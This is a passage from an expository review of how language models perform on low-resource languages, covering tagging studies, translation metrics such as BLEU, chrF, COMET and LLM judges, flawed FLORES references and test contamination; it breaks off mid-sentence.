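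The models received the list of about 60 permitted tags and had to tabulate every word with its dictionary form and tag. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues gave them 0, 5, 50 or 500 tagged words as examples. For comparison, they trained PIE, a small neural network designed for such languages, on up to 5,000 tagged words. The table shows accuracy on about 300 words per language from a different work than the examples.

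| Language | GPT-4o tags, no examples | GPT-4o tags, 500 examples | GPT-4o dictionary forms, 500 examples | PIE tags, 5,000 training words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek | 81.1% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 47.6% |
| Classical Armenian | 78.1% | 87.1% | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Old Georgian | 75.4% | 84.2% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Syriac | 39.6% | 71.1% | 64.1% | 51.8% |

Always choosing the most common tag would score only about 20%, so GPT-4o did well in three of the languages even without examples. Mistral Large, whose weights are public, did slightly better with 500 examples in Georgian (86.9%) and Syriac (72.8%). PIE scored low because it had too little training data. In an earlier study by two of the researchers, the same system reached over 92% in Armenian, Georgian and Syriac after training on larger collections.

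Vidal-Gorène and colleagues also report that tagging in Greek, Armenian and Georgian stayed above 0.85 F1 on words that did not occur in the study's training text. They give no breakdown for this figure. The words may still have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, since all the texts come from published editions.

Syriac's scores are lower partly because of the output format. Syriac often attaches prepositions and conjunctions to the next word, and in 46.5% of the test words the model had to mark the join with an @ sign and tag each part. When a model misplaced the sign, the columns of its table could become misaligned. After a limited check by hand, Vidal-Gorène and colleagues suspect that the models know more Syriac than their scores show. They recommend a more robust output format, which would also be an easy way to test this suspicion.

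### Tagging Tigrinya dictionary entries

*LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026) tested eight small open models on Tigrinya, which has about ten million speakers. The models scored 73% to 80% on parts of speech and 70.5% to 77% on features such as gender and number. When translating from English, they scored 21.8 to 26.5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

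The 75% tagging accuracy and the 25 BLEU for translation are on different scales, so they don't show that the models are better at tagging than at translation. The test items are also dictionary entries that average 1.37 Tigrinya words, which leaves almost no word order to interpret and few word sequences for BLEU to count. The tagging results are inconsistent too, because a published table of correct and mistaken tags works out to 64% accuracy, lower than the score of any of the eight models.

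Tagging whole sentences in living languages, as AfroBench does, is a better test of whether a model can use context.

### Why tagging can succeed where writing fails

A tagger labels words that are already in the sentence. In the Fijian sentence, "verb" is the correct label for both *kana* and *kania*, so tagging doesn't require knowing which of them belongs there, as writing the sentence would.

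The same few words also make up much of any text. In the Greek test, 48% of the distinct dictionary forms had appeared in the training text, and these made up 63% of all the words in the test. A model that recognises the common particles and conjunctions can often work out whether an unfamiliar word between them is a noun or a verb. Word endings also help, just as "-ed" tells an English reader that "glorped" is probably a verb.

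Finding dictionary forms is a small writing task, because the model has to spell each form instead of choosing from a list. With 500 examples, GPT-4o scored 11 points lower on this than on tagging in Armenian, 10 points lower in Georgian and 7 points lower in Syriac. In Armenian, models sometimes recognised the word but gave its modern spelling where the classical one was correct.

Scoring each word separately also makes tagging look more reliable than writing. If a model gets each word right 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the words right in only about a quarter of ten-word sentences:

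0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

A tagger with that record still saves a linguist a lot of work, though a writer who made a mistake in three out of four sentences would be much less useful.

Tagging depends partly on word endings and word order, so good results in Greek and Armenian suggest that models don't always fail at tasks that involve grammar. The results don't show how much a lack of training text hurts tagging, because neither study tested English.

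### Knowing about a language and knowing it

A model may write "three cats" correctly but fail to choose "plural suffix" when asked how English marks plurals. The quiz by Arčon and colleagues tests this ability to answer questions about a language's features, and covers 2,660 languages. One question is whether a language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". Another is whether its set of consonants is small, moderately small, average, moderately large or large. The correct answer to that one depends on the cutoffs used in the atlas behind the quiz.

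GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B 24.6%, while guessing would score 23.4%. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would score 53.9% without any knowledge of individual languages, so the models did not even default to what most languages do.

Accuracy rose with Joshi and colleagues' resource classes. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.73 in a sample of 100 languages with at least 95 questions each. It was only 0.23 across all the languages, but many were scored on just a few questions, which makes their scores unreliable. GPT-4o scored 69.8% on English (class 5) and 70.2% on Hebrew (class 3), but 27.8% on Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, and 25.4% on Maricopa, a language of Arizona.

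Some evidence suggests that models learn these facts from descriptions of languages. GPT-4o did better on areas of grammar that return more Google results, with a correlation of 0.72 across nine areas, though Llama showed almost no such pattern. The size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of accuracy for all three models, but languages with large Wikipedias also tend to have more written about them in English, so this result doesn't settle where the models learned the facts. A model that fails on Imonda may have seen too little Imonda or too few books about it, and only testing it on Imonda sentences could show which.

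## Scoring translations when few people can check them

Translation tests need a way to give partial credit because most sentences have several good translations and many bad ones, whereas a tag or a topic label is either right or wrong. The obvious way is to ask someone who reads both languages, but such people are hardest to find for the languages in which models do worst. Most of the cheaper substitutes miss some grammatical errors.

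### Human rating

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most detailed rating method. Raters mark each error, name its type and grade its severity, and the severities add up to a score. A researcher studying syntax needs to count wrong verb endings separately from wrong words, and the error types make that possible.

Even trained raters disagree about what counts as an error. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations. One linguist found only 47% of the errors the others had marked. They agreed more often on which of two translations was better, about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

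Finding raters at all is the bigger problem for low-resource languages. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) recruited seven raters for Fongbe, or Fon, which has 2.3 million speakers. The raters scored their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5, their reading at 3.0 and their writing at 2.0, because few schools teach written Fongbe. Such raters can tell whether a translation makes sense, but may be less sure about its spelling and tone marks.

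### BLEU

BLEU, the score used in the Tigrinya test, counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference, meaning a translation by a person:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₂, for example, is the share of the translation's two-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

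BLEU is quick, free and repeatable, and anyone can calculate it without knowing the language. But it treats a nearly correct word as completely wrong. The Hausa for "book" is *littafi* and for "books" is *littattafai*. A model that writes the singular instead of the plural gets no more credit for that word than if it had written the word for "table". This affects scores most in languages that express a lot of grammar within each word, because each word has more forms to get wrong. BLEU also gives no credit for a correct synonym.

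### chrF and a worked example

chrF also needs a reference, but it compares sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. P is the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, averaged in the same way.

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β is normally 2, which gives R more weight than P. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words.

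In Swahili, "The children are counting money at the market" is *Watoto wanahesabu pesa sokoni*, where the verb's prefix *wa-* agrees with the plural subject. Suppose this is the reference translation and a model writes *anahesabu*, with the singular prefix *a-*. The mistake is as basic as "the children is counting", but the model's verb differs from the reference by only one letter.

The reference has 26 single letters, and the faulty version contains 25 of them. It also contains 23 of the 25 two-letter sequences, and so on down to 15 of the 21 six-letter sequences. R averages 0.845 over the six lengths and P averages 0.882, so:

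chrF = 5 × 0.882 × 0.845 / (4 × 0.882 + 0.845) ≈ 0.852

The table compares this with a correct translation that uses *fedha*, another word for money, instead of *pesa*. All scores are out of 100, and BLEU uses the usual smoothing for short texts.

| Translation | Grammatical | BLEU | chrF | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watoto anahesabu pesa sokoni* | No | 35.4 | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| *Watoto wanahesabu fedha sokoni* | Yes | 35.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 |

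BLEU gives both translations the same score, since each has one word that differs from the reference. chrF and chrF++ score the ungrammatical one higher. The penalty for the wrong prefix also shrinks as the text gets longer. In an otherwise perfect sentence of about 130 letters, the same error would lower chrF by less than three points.

Surface metrics compare only spellings, so they can understate grammatical errors. A model that gets the stems right but many of the agreement markers wrong can still score fairly well on chrF. The size of a drop in chrF therefore doesn't show how much syntax contributes, because the grammar may be poor even when the drop is small, and a large drop may come from vocabulary.

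chrF++ still seems to be the safer of the surface metrics. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings in many translation directions. Between two high-resource languages, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for BLEU and 0.42 for chrF++. Between two low-resource languages, it fell to 0.26 for BLEU but only to 0.39 for chrF++. Neither correlation is strong. For translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, every automatic metric missed two things that the raters penalised, which were poor fluency and the use of Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian.

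### Learned metrics such as COMET

COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the original, the translation and a reference. A related version, CometKiwi, doesn't need the reference. Both can treat *pesa* and *fedha*, two Swahili words for money, as synonyms, which makes them more useful than BLEU in languages that are well represented in their training data.

A learned metric needs training data in the language it scores. COMET is built on XLM-R, whose pretraining languages include Hausa but not Fongbe. Some papers exclude languages that COMET doesn't cover. *PAMT* (2026), for instance, used COMET's language support as one of two filters on its FLORES+ test languages, which left 59. This avoids unreliable scores, but it removes languages that may have the largest losses. AfriCOMET and *SSA-COMET* (2025) instead adapt COMET to African languages.

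Adjovi and colleagues tested how reliable these metrics are. Four models translated up to 10,000 English sentences into Hausa and Fongbe. Three native or fluent speakers of each language then rated 50 sentences from every model except Qwen, which was excluded because its automatic scores were so low. The table shows the Fongbe results, with automatic scores from a sample of 2,500 sentences.

| Model | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | Human rating (1 to 5) |
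|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2 | 18.6 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.9 | 9.0 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.432 | Not rated |

COMET ranked the four models in the reverse order of BLEU and chrF++. It put Gemini last, although Gemini was the only model whose Fongbe the raters found even slightly usable.

In Hausa, the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini (4.46) to Claude (4.19) and Gemini (3.37), while BLEU, chrF++ and COMET all ranked Claude first. chrF++ also placed GPT-4o Mini 0.1 points behind Gemini, but that order reversed in the sample of 10,000. The remaining disagreement is over two good systems with similar scores, which is much less worrying than what happened in Fongbe.

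Adjovi and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between surface metrics and raters in Fongbe, and 0.5 in Hausa. These figures don't match the rankings in the paper, where the second and third systems in Fongbe are in one order under BLEU and the opposite order under the raters. With three systems, one such swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether the metrics agree with raters.

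They also recommend using at least 2,500 sentences, because Claude's BLEU score in Hausa was 2.8 on a sample of 1,000 sentences and 14.9 on the sample of 10,000. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large difference with 1,000 sentences, so a failed run seems a better explanation. The reference translations, which came from the web, were another source of error. A check of 50 found an average quality of 2.9 out of 5. One "Fongbe" reference was Chinese written in Latin letters.

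BERTScore, another learned metric, measures the similarity between XLM-R's representations of two texts. Every system, including Qwen, scored between 0.83 and 0.88 in both languages. XLM-R's representations of even unrelated sentences were almost identical, with an average similarity above 0.99. This makes BERTScore nearly useless here, though the fault may not be specific to low-resource languages, since the study didn't run the same check on English.

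### A language model as judge

A large language model can follow the same instructions as a human rater, reading the original and the translation, then marking and grading the errors. It can also name the error types, and it doesn't need a reference translation. Popov and colleagues' best setup combined three models. It found 60% of the errors that the linguists had marked in Russian, a larger share than a third linguist found, at about a twentieth of the cost. It chose the better of two translations 69% of the time, somewhat less often than the linguists did.

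These results come from Russian and five other pairs among English, German, Chinese, Czech and Italian. They don't carry over to Fongbe, where the judge may be no better at the language than the model it scores. Judges can miss grammar in particular, as most models did on M-GATE's deliberately hard sentences.

Low-resource languages also lack the examples needed to correct a judge. When Popov and colleagues showed the judge examples carefully marked by several linguists, it found more errors, but it did slightly worse with examples from a standard evaluation campaign than with none. They could pay linguists to agree on good examples for Russian, but this is much harder to arrange in a language with few trained translators.

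### Round-trip translation and the LiT test

Round-trip translation doesn't require a judge who knows the low-resource language. A model translates an English text into that language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts. Nobody has to write a reference translation, so researchers can use new texts that aren't in any model's training data.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that knowledge tests are a poor measure of language ability, and offer a round-trip translation test called Lost in Translation (LiT) as an alternative. It has 200 English texts, including research abstracts, slang and passages with implied meanings. The model translates each text through eight sequences of four languages, which makes 1,600 samples. In the African sequence, for example, it translates from English into Swahili, then Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and finally back into English.

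The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, so several critical errors can push a score below zero. A score of 80 is a common threshold for a usable translation. The table gives average scores for Gemini 3 Flash and three open models.

| Model | High-resource sequences | Medium-resource sequences | African sequence | South American sequence | Average of last two |
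|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 | −6.2 | 33.2 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 88.5 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |

The open models fall from above 88 to below 50, and nearly all of the drop comes at the last step. Gemma does fairly well on the African sequence and fails completely on the South American one, which includes Quechua and Guarani, so the low-resource average describes neither. The test can't show which language caused the failure, because errors build up over five translations and a single language the model handles badly can ruin the whole sequence. A model may also score poorly because it misreads a good translation when translating it back.

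The main evidence that LiT measures something users care about is its rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Skorobogat and colleagues calculated this from six model configurations, using simple round trips through Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. These are all widely used languages with plenty of text, so the correlation doesn't validate the test for Hausa or Quechua, or for long sequences.

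A more basic weakness for a study of syntax is that a model may recover the meaning of its own ungrammatical text. If it writes *Watoto anahesabu pesa sokoni*, it can easily translate this back as "The children are counting money at the market" and lose no points. The same is true of the Fijian sentence with *kana* instead of *kania*, because English does not mark the difference between the two forms. Round trips therefore penalize a grammatical error only when it changes the meaning.

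Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that awkward phrasing and the wrong level of formality can disappear when a text is translated back into English. To see how much this matters, they ran the same sequences on 60 more English texts that contained idioms, ambiguous words and confusing sentence structures. The models ranked in much the same order as before, and stronger models often kept an awkward phrase instead of repairing it. This is some reassurance about idioms that a model has translated too literally, but the objection about grammar remains, because nobody checked the sentences in the other languages for wrong endings or agreement.

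The extra texts provide weak evidence about which kinds of English are hard to translate. Averaged over all models and sequences, 35% of translations of idioms reached the threshold of 80, compared with 40% for texts with confusing syntax and 55% for abstract uses of physical words, such as "a heavy decision". Each group has only 12 texts, so the difference between idioms and syntax may be due to chance, but confusing syntax did not stand out as the hardest.

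### Faults in the FLORES references

BLEU, chrF and COMET are only as reliable as their reference translations, which for many low-resource languages come from FLORES. The collection began with two languages, grew to 101 and then about 200, and continues as FLORES+. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) set a minimum quality score of 90% for each language in the 101-language version.

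In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked a native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 translations. A critical error is one that makes the text unfit for use.

| Language | Correct translations out of 50 | Translations with critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani (mainly Iran) | 12 | 1 |
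| Jinghpaw (mainly Myanmar) | 1 | 13 |

In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw reference translation, somebody tells people to move aside and to organise the houses that are blocking the way. A model that translated the English correctly would lose points for not matching this reference.

Because each language had only one checker, some of these judgements may be a matter of taste. Most of the South Azerbaijani errors were in spelling, which varies in that language, and they often involved an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. The Jinghpaw errors are harder to dismiss, since the checker found 22 sentences with mistranslations, 20 with omissions and 13 with wrong grammar.

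Some problems with the reference translations come from the English originals, which are taken from news, travel and educational pages. The Jinghpaw checker knew of no accepted word for a "net point" in tennis or a "pit stop" in motor racing. The reference for such a sentence reflects how the translator coped with missing vocabulary.

These faults can make an improvement look like a decline. Taguchi and colleagues trained a small translation model further on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web text. Its BLEU score from English into Jinghpaw rose from 13.1 to 21.2 on a separate set of dialogues, but fell from 9.7 to 3.9 on FLORES+. The change of subject matter probably explains part of the fall, and the bad references may explain some of the rest.

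Other languages have had similar problems. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), native speakers revised the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu texts. The paper also lists user complaints that the "Cantonese" sentences were in Mandarin and that several Arabic dialects were almost identical to Standard Arabic. SIB-200 and Belebele use the same translations, so they may contain the same errors.

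### Test sentences in the training data

FLORES is public, so a model may have been trained on its translations. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Bloomz, whose developers disclosed that they trained it on FLORES. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating FLORES sentences into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero from English into those three languages, because it had memorised the FLORES translations without learning to translate.

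Test-set contamination also spreads between languages. Because FLORES has the same sentences in every language, a model that has memorised the Tamil version can produce it from any source that it partly recognises. Bloomz had no training in Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few other languages. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages, its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points for pairs it had not trained on, such as French to Tamil. COMET scores fell for most pairs, so the translations probably got worse as BLEU rose.

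Few models are likely to be as contaminated as Bloomz. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) replaced names and other local details in 200 FLORES sentences and had 32 open models translate the new versions into English from 21 languages and dialects. Scores changed by only half a BLEU point on average. Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X lost more than eight points, which suggests that they had adapted too closely to FLORES, although they rarely reproduced the removed words. The test covered only translation into English, so it can't detect memorised references in low-resource languages.

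Contamination can also be concentrated in one language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) searched a training collection for the openings of FLORES sentences in 208 languages and found none in 72% of the languages, but 7,155 occurrences in Samoan. A model trained on that collection could look better at Samoan than it is because it has already seen parts of the test.

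## Testing translation and free writing

In *ChatGPT MT* (2023), Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues tested ChatGPT's translation of FLORES-200 sentences across 204 languages. ChatGPT did worse than traditional translation systems in 84.1% of the languages. It beat NLLB, the translation model that Adelani and colleagues later used with IrokoBench, in 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones.

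Newer models translate far better. In M-GATE's translation task, which uses a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o (released in 2024) scored 0.05 for translating into Tigrinya and back, while GPT-5.5 (released in 2026) scored 0.77. Burkert and colleagues did not test dedicated translation systems, so these scores don't show whether chatbots have overtaken them in the languages where ChatGPT fell short.

### Forty-three languages of Ghana

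*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu et al., 2026) tested 19 models zero-shot on translation between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, most of which no major translation benchmark had included. It used 200 Bible verses per language, because no other source covered as many of the languages. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Model | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6 | 29.2 |
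| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K2 (best open model) | 16.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 19.9 |

The chrF scores are low even for the best model, and everyday text would probably be harder. Bible translations are among the few texts that exist in many of these languages, so the models may have seen some of the verses in training.

The ranking of languages is less reliable than the ranking of models. Siwu, which has few speakers, came first, averaging 25.7 across all the models, ahead of the much more widely spoken Twi (21.8). Nkonya came last, at 11.7. Moore and colleagues suggest that the quality of each Bible translation affected the scores, and memorised verses could also have affected them. Twi came first on a separate accuracy score in the same paper.

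The paper also doesn't state whether the models translated into or out of English. Its description of the Ghanaian Bibles as the reference text suggests that the models translated out of English.

Moore and colleagues conclude that no model was both good and consistent across languages. They measured consistency by how little a model's scores varied, so a model that fails in every language counts as consistent. The best models' scores varied widely, so a good average is a poor guide to how well a model translates into Ga or Nzema.

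### How M-GATE tests translation

M-GATE's translation task uses the same 100 English sentences for 29 languages, so its scores are comparable across languages, unlike those of its grammar task. A model translates each sentence into the target language and then, in a separate request without the original, back into English. Each round trip involves only one language besides English, so a low score points to that language, whereas a low score on one of the LiT test's four-language sequences doesn't show which language caused it.

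Most of the sentences have between six and 20 words. Two language models drafted them, and experts then revised or replaced them. Each sentence tests one way in which translation can lose meaning:

| Category | Sentences | Example of what has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse pragmatics | 26 | The hint of dishonesty in "I'm not saying he lied, but..." |
| Fixed expressions | 15 | Heavy rain in "It's raining cats and dogs" |
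| Implicit content | 14 | The contrast between calling a man a Casanova and a Walter Mitty |
| Structural complexity | 14 | That an agreement was never ratified, in a long sentence beginning "Had the agreement..." |
| Word sense | 13 | That a composer who "scored" a film wrote its music |
| Exact reference | 12 | Fourteen people who each receive one-fortieth of a settlement |
| Control | 6 | "The children played in the yard until dinner was ready" |

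Pragmatic meaning is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words, such as an accusation or a polite refusal. Burkert and colleagues use the control sentences, which have no special difficulty, to check that the test works.

Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the original with the version that comes back. They score it from 1 (the key meaning is gone) to 5 (it is fully preserved), and they ignore differences in wording. Burkert and colleagues average the three scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

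normalised score = (average score − 1) / 4

A normalised score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a 3, which the judges give when the output keeps the core meaning but loses or changes something substantial.

Three professional linguists checked the judges by scoring 300 round trips under the same rules. The judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average, slightly above the correlation of about 0.71 between any two linguists, so the judges are a reasonable substitute. Agreement was just as good for low-resource languages because both groups compared only English texts, so the check does not show whether the Tigrinya or Fijian translations in between were good.

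The judges were slightly harsher than the linguists on high-resource languages, by 0.29 points on the five-point scale, but not on low-resource ones. M-GATE may therefore slightly understate the gap between high- and low-resource languages. On average, the three judges scored models from their own company about 0.025 points too high, and nearly all of this bias came from the Google judge.

The scores below come from the 50 sentences on which four strong models had done worst, so scores on ordinary sentences would be higher.

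### Scores and the amount of text

Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Across the 29 languages, the average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. This means that each tenfold increase in a language's share of web pages goes with roughly the same gain in score. Between Fijian and German, that gain is about 0.12.

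The correlation was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other 19, so the link is not just a difference between European languages and the rest.

Maltese is the main exception. It has about 0.003% of the pages, like Kinyarwanda, but it scored 0.74, while a straight line from Fijian to German would predict about 0.47. Burkert and colleagues point out that Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which produces large amounts of carefully translated text. If they are right, a modest amount of parallel text can make up for a shortage of web pages.

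The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows scores for six of the ten languages in the lowest tier, and the average over all ten.

| Model | Maltese | Tagalog | Kinyarwanda | Tigrinya | Fijian | Quechua | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
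| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Llama 3.3 lost almost all the meaning in Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Fijian and Quechua, while the best models preserved most of it. Even GPT-5.5 scored clearly lower in these languages than in the nine high-resource languages, where it averaged 0.89.

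Burkert and colleagues fitted a trend to the 53 models by release date, from May 2024 to June 2026. The average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the average for high-resource languages from 0.82 to 0.85. High-resource scores had little room to rise, which explains part of the difference in gains. The trend also combines different models from different companies, few of them released before 2025.

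Reasoning before answering accounts for some of the improvement. It raised translation scores in all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made, by 0.05 on average. GPT-5.5 gained much more in some of the lowest-resource languages. High reasoning raised its score from 0.38 to 0.64 in Quechua and from 0.53 to 0.74 in Guarani, but its Maltese score stayed about the same. Reasoning adds no new Quechua text to the model's training, so GPT-5.5 must have learned more Quechua than it uses when it answers immediately.

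Models that translated well did not always do well on M-GATE's grammar task. Across models, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.56. The GPT-5 models were among the best translators but did poorly on grammar, while the Mistral models translated badly but ranked in the upper half on grammar. This contrast is partly misleading because Mistral Large 3 scored above the median model on grammar with exactly 0 in every low-resource language, which is the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

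### Does translation lose pragmatics or grammar?

Burkert and colleagues conclude that models lose meaning "pragmatically rather than lexically or syntactically". Averaged over models, implicit content (0.62) and discourse pragmatics (0.63) had the lowest scores of the seven categories, while the control sentences scored 0.79. If the losses in low-resource languages had the same cause, syntax would explain little of them, at least in translation.

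The averages show which English sentences are hardest to translate, but they don't explain why Fijian scores lower than German. The German and Fijian scores come from the same sentences and differ by 0.59, more than three times the 0.17 gap between the control sentences and implicit content.

The control sentences provide a rough check on the lowest tier. If the other 19 languages averaged 0.95 on them, the ten low-resource languages must have averaged about 0.49 to bring the overall figure down to 0.79:

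(29 × 0.79 − 19 × 0.95) / 10 ≈ 0.49

The 0.95 is an assumption, but its exact value matters little as long as the other languages did well, since even perfect scores in those languages would leave the lowest tier at 0.39. "The children played in the yard until dinner was ready" contains no hint or allusion to miss, so a model that can't preserve it has lost something in the words or the grammar. Pragmatics is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses in the lowest tier, although we can't tell from the control scores how much of the rest is due to syntax.

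Some evidence points the other way. While building the test, Burkert and colleagues tried 133 candidate sentences with a leading model in seven languages, including Fijian and Kinyarwanda. Most supposed difficulties, such as numbers, idioms and counterfactuals, caused few problems. The most consistent failure involved passages about two people of the same gender, where only the context shows whom each pronoun refers to. "She dismissed his concerns", for example, would become "the concerns were dismissed", which omits who dismissed them. This happened in all resource tiers. But they tested only one strong model, and the results may not apply to models that are weak in Fijian.

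The labels also affect the scores for each category. Burkert and colleagues moved some sentences from structural complexity to discourse pragmatics because context, rather than grammar, determines who did what. That label fits the English originals, but if a translation gets the roles wrong because the model chose the wrong verb form or case ending in Fijian, the mistake still counts as an error in discourse pragmatics. They also replaced 22 of the easiest sentences with ones that had exposed this weakness, which helps to explain why discourse pragmatics became one of the hardest categories.

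Finally, round-trip translation can hide grammatical errors, so the test detects lost hints better than wrong endings. The conclusion about pragmatics is most convincing for strong models in languages they handle well, where they make few other errors.

### Translating into and out of the same language

One would expect models to translate out of a low-resource language better than into it, just as a person may be able to read a language without being able to write it. M-GATE can't test this because its score combines both directions.

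*FormosanBench* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested translation in both directions between Mandarin and three indigenous languages of Taiwan: Amis, Atayal and Paiwan. Taiwan's indigenous languages have fewer than 200,000 speakers in total. The grammar of these three also makes them hard for models. The verb comes first, and both its form and the markers on the nouns change according to which participant the sentence highlights. Paiwan can arrange "Zepulj eats sweet potatoes" in four ways.

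Without fine-tuning, every model failed in both directions. The best zero-shot BLEU score was 0.36 out of 100, which a small version of GPT-4o got when translating into Paiwan. Ten examples in the prompt hardly helped Mistral, a small open model. Only NLLB reached scores high enough to compare, after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,200 to 3,900 sentence pairs per language.

| Language | Out of the language, into Mandarin | Into the language, from Mandarin |
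|---|---|---|
| Amis | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Atayal | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Paiwan | 7.6 | 6.4 |

After fine-tuning, the models unexpectedly did better at writing Amis and Atayal than at translating them into Mandarin. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction before fine-tuning, and they suggest that the models benefited from knowing Mandarin and from token overlap. That doesn't explain how a model could learn to write some Amis but score exactly zero when translating Amis into Mandarin, a language with far more text.

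The scoring method may have caused the zeros. BLEU counts matching words, and Mandarin does not put spaces between words. Software that relies on spaces treats a whole Mandarin clause as one long word, so a translation that differs by one character gets no credit for the rest of the clause. Researchers normally avoid this by first splitting Mandarin text into characters or words. If Lin and colleagues did not, the zeros don't measure how well NLLB translated from Amis.

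Even with correct settings, BLEU scores for the two directions are not strictly comparable, because the same mistake lowers the score by different amounts in different languages. The Swahili sentence *Watoto wanahesabu pesa sokoni* has four words, while its English translation, "The children are counting money at the market", has eight. Each version below contains one agreement error.

| Translation | Correct form | Words that match | BLEU |
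|---|---|---|---|
| *Watoto anahesabu pesa sokoni* | *wanahesabu* | 3 of 4 | 35.4 |
| The children is counting money at the market | are | 7 of 8 | 59.5 |

The Swahili translation scores 24 points lower for the same mistake because the error affects a quarter of its words instead of an eighth. A lower BLEU score for translation into Swahili than out of it would therefore not prove that the model is worse at writing Swahili than at reading it. chrF reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since languages also differ in the length and variety of their words.

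A better comparison would have bilingual raters use one scale to judge how much meaning is preserved in each direction. Comparing models is also safer than comparing directions, because within each direction both models are scored the same way. For example, one model might beat another by five points when translating into Amis and by 20 points when translating out of it, and each of those gaps would come from a single scoring method.

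### Summaries in the wrong language

A summary gives the model more choice over what to write than a translation does, but it still has to be in the right language. Lin and colleagues tested summarisation with Wikipedia articles in Amis, Atayal and Paiwan. The models read the body of each article and summarised it in the same language, and the article's introduction was the reference summary. The instruction was written in Mandarin and prohibited the use of Chinese or English.

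Many of the zero-shot summaries nevertheless contained Mandarin words and only a few words of the right language. A Mandarin instruction may have encouraged this, but the models understood it and probably could not write enough Atayal to comply.

Lin and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. On Amis, Mistral scored 24.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 14.5. Mistral did not necessarily write better Amis, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a long summary that makes no sense can still score points by mentioning the right names and places.

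Adding ten example summaries to the prompt changed GPT-4o's scores by very different amounts:

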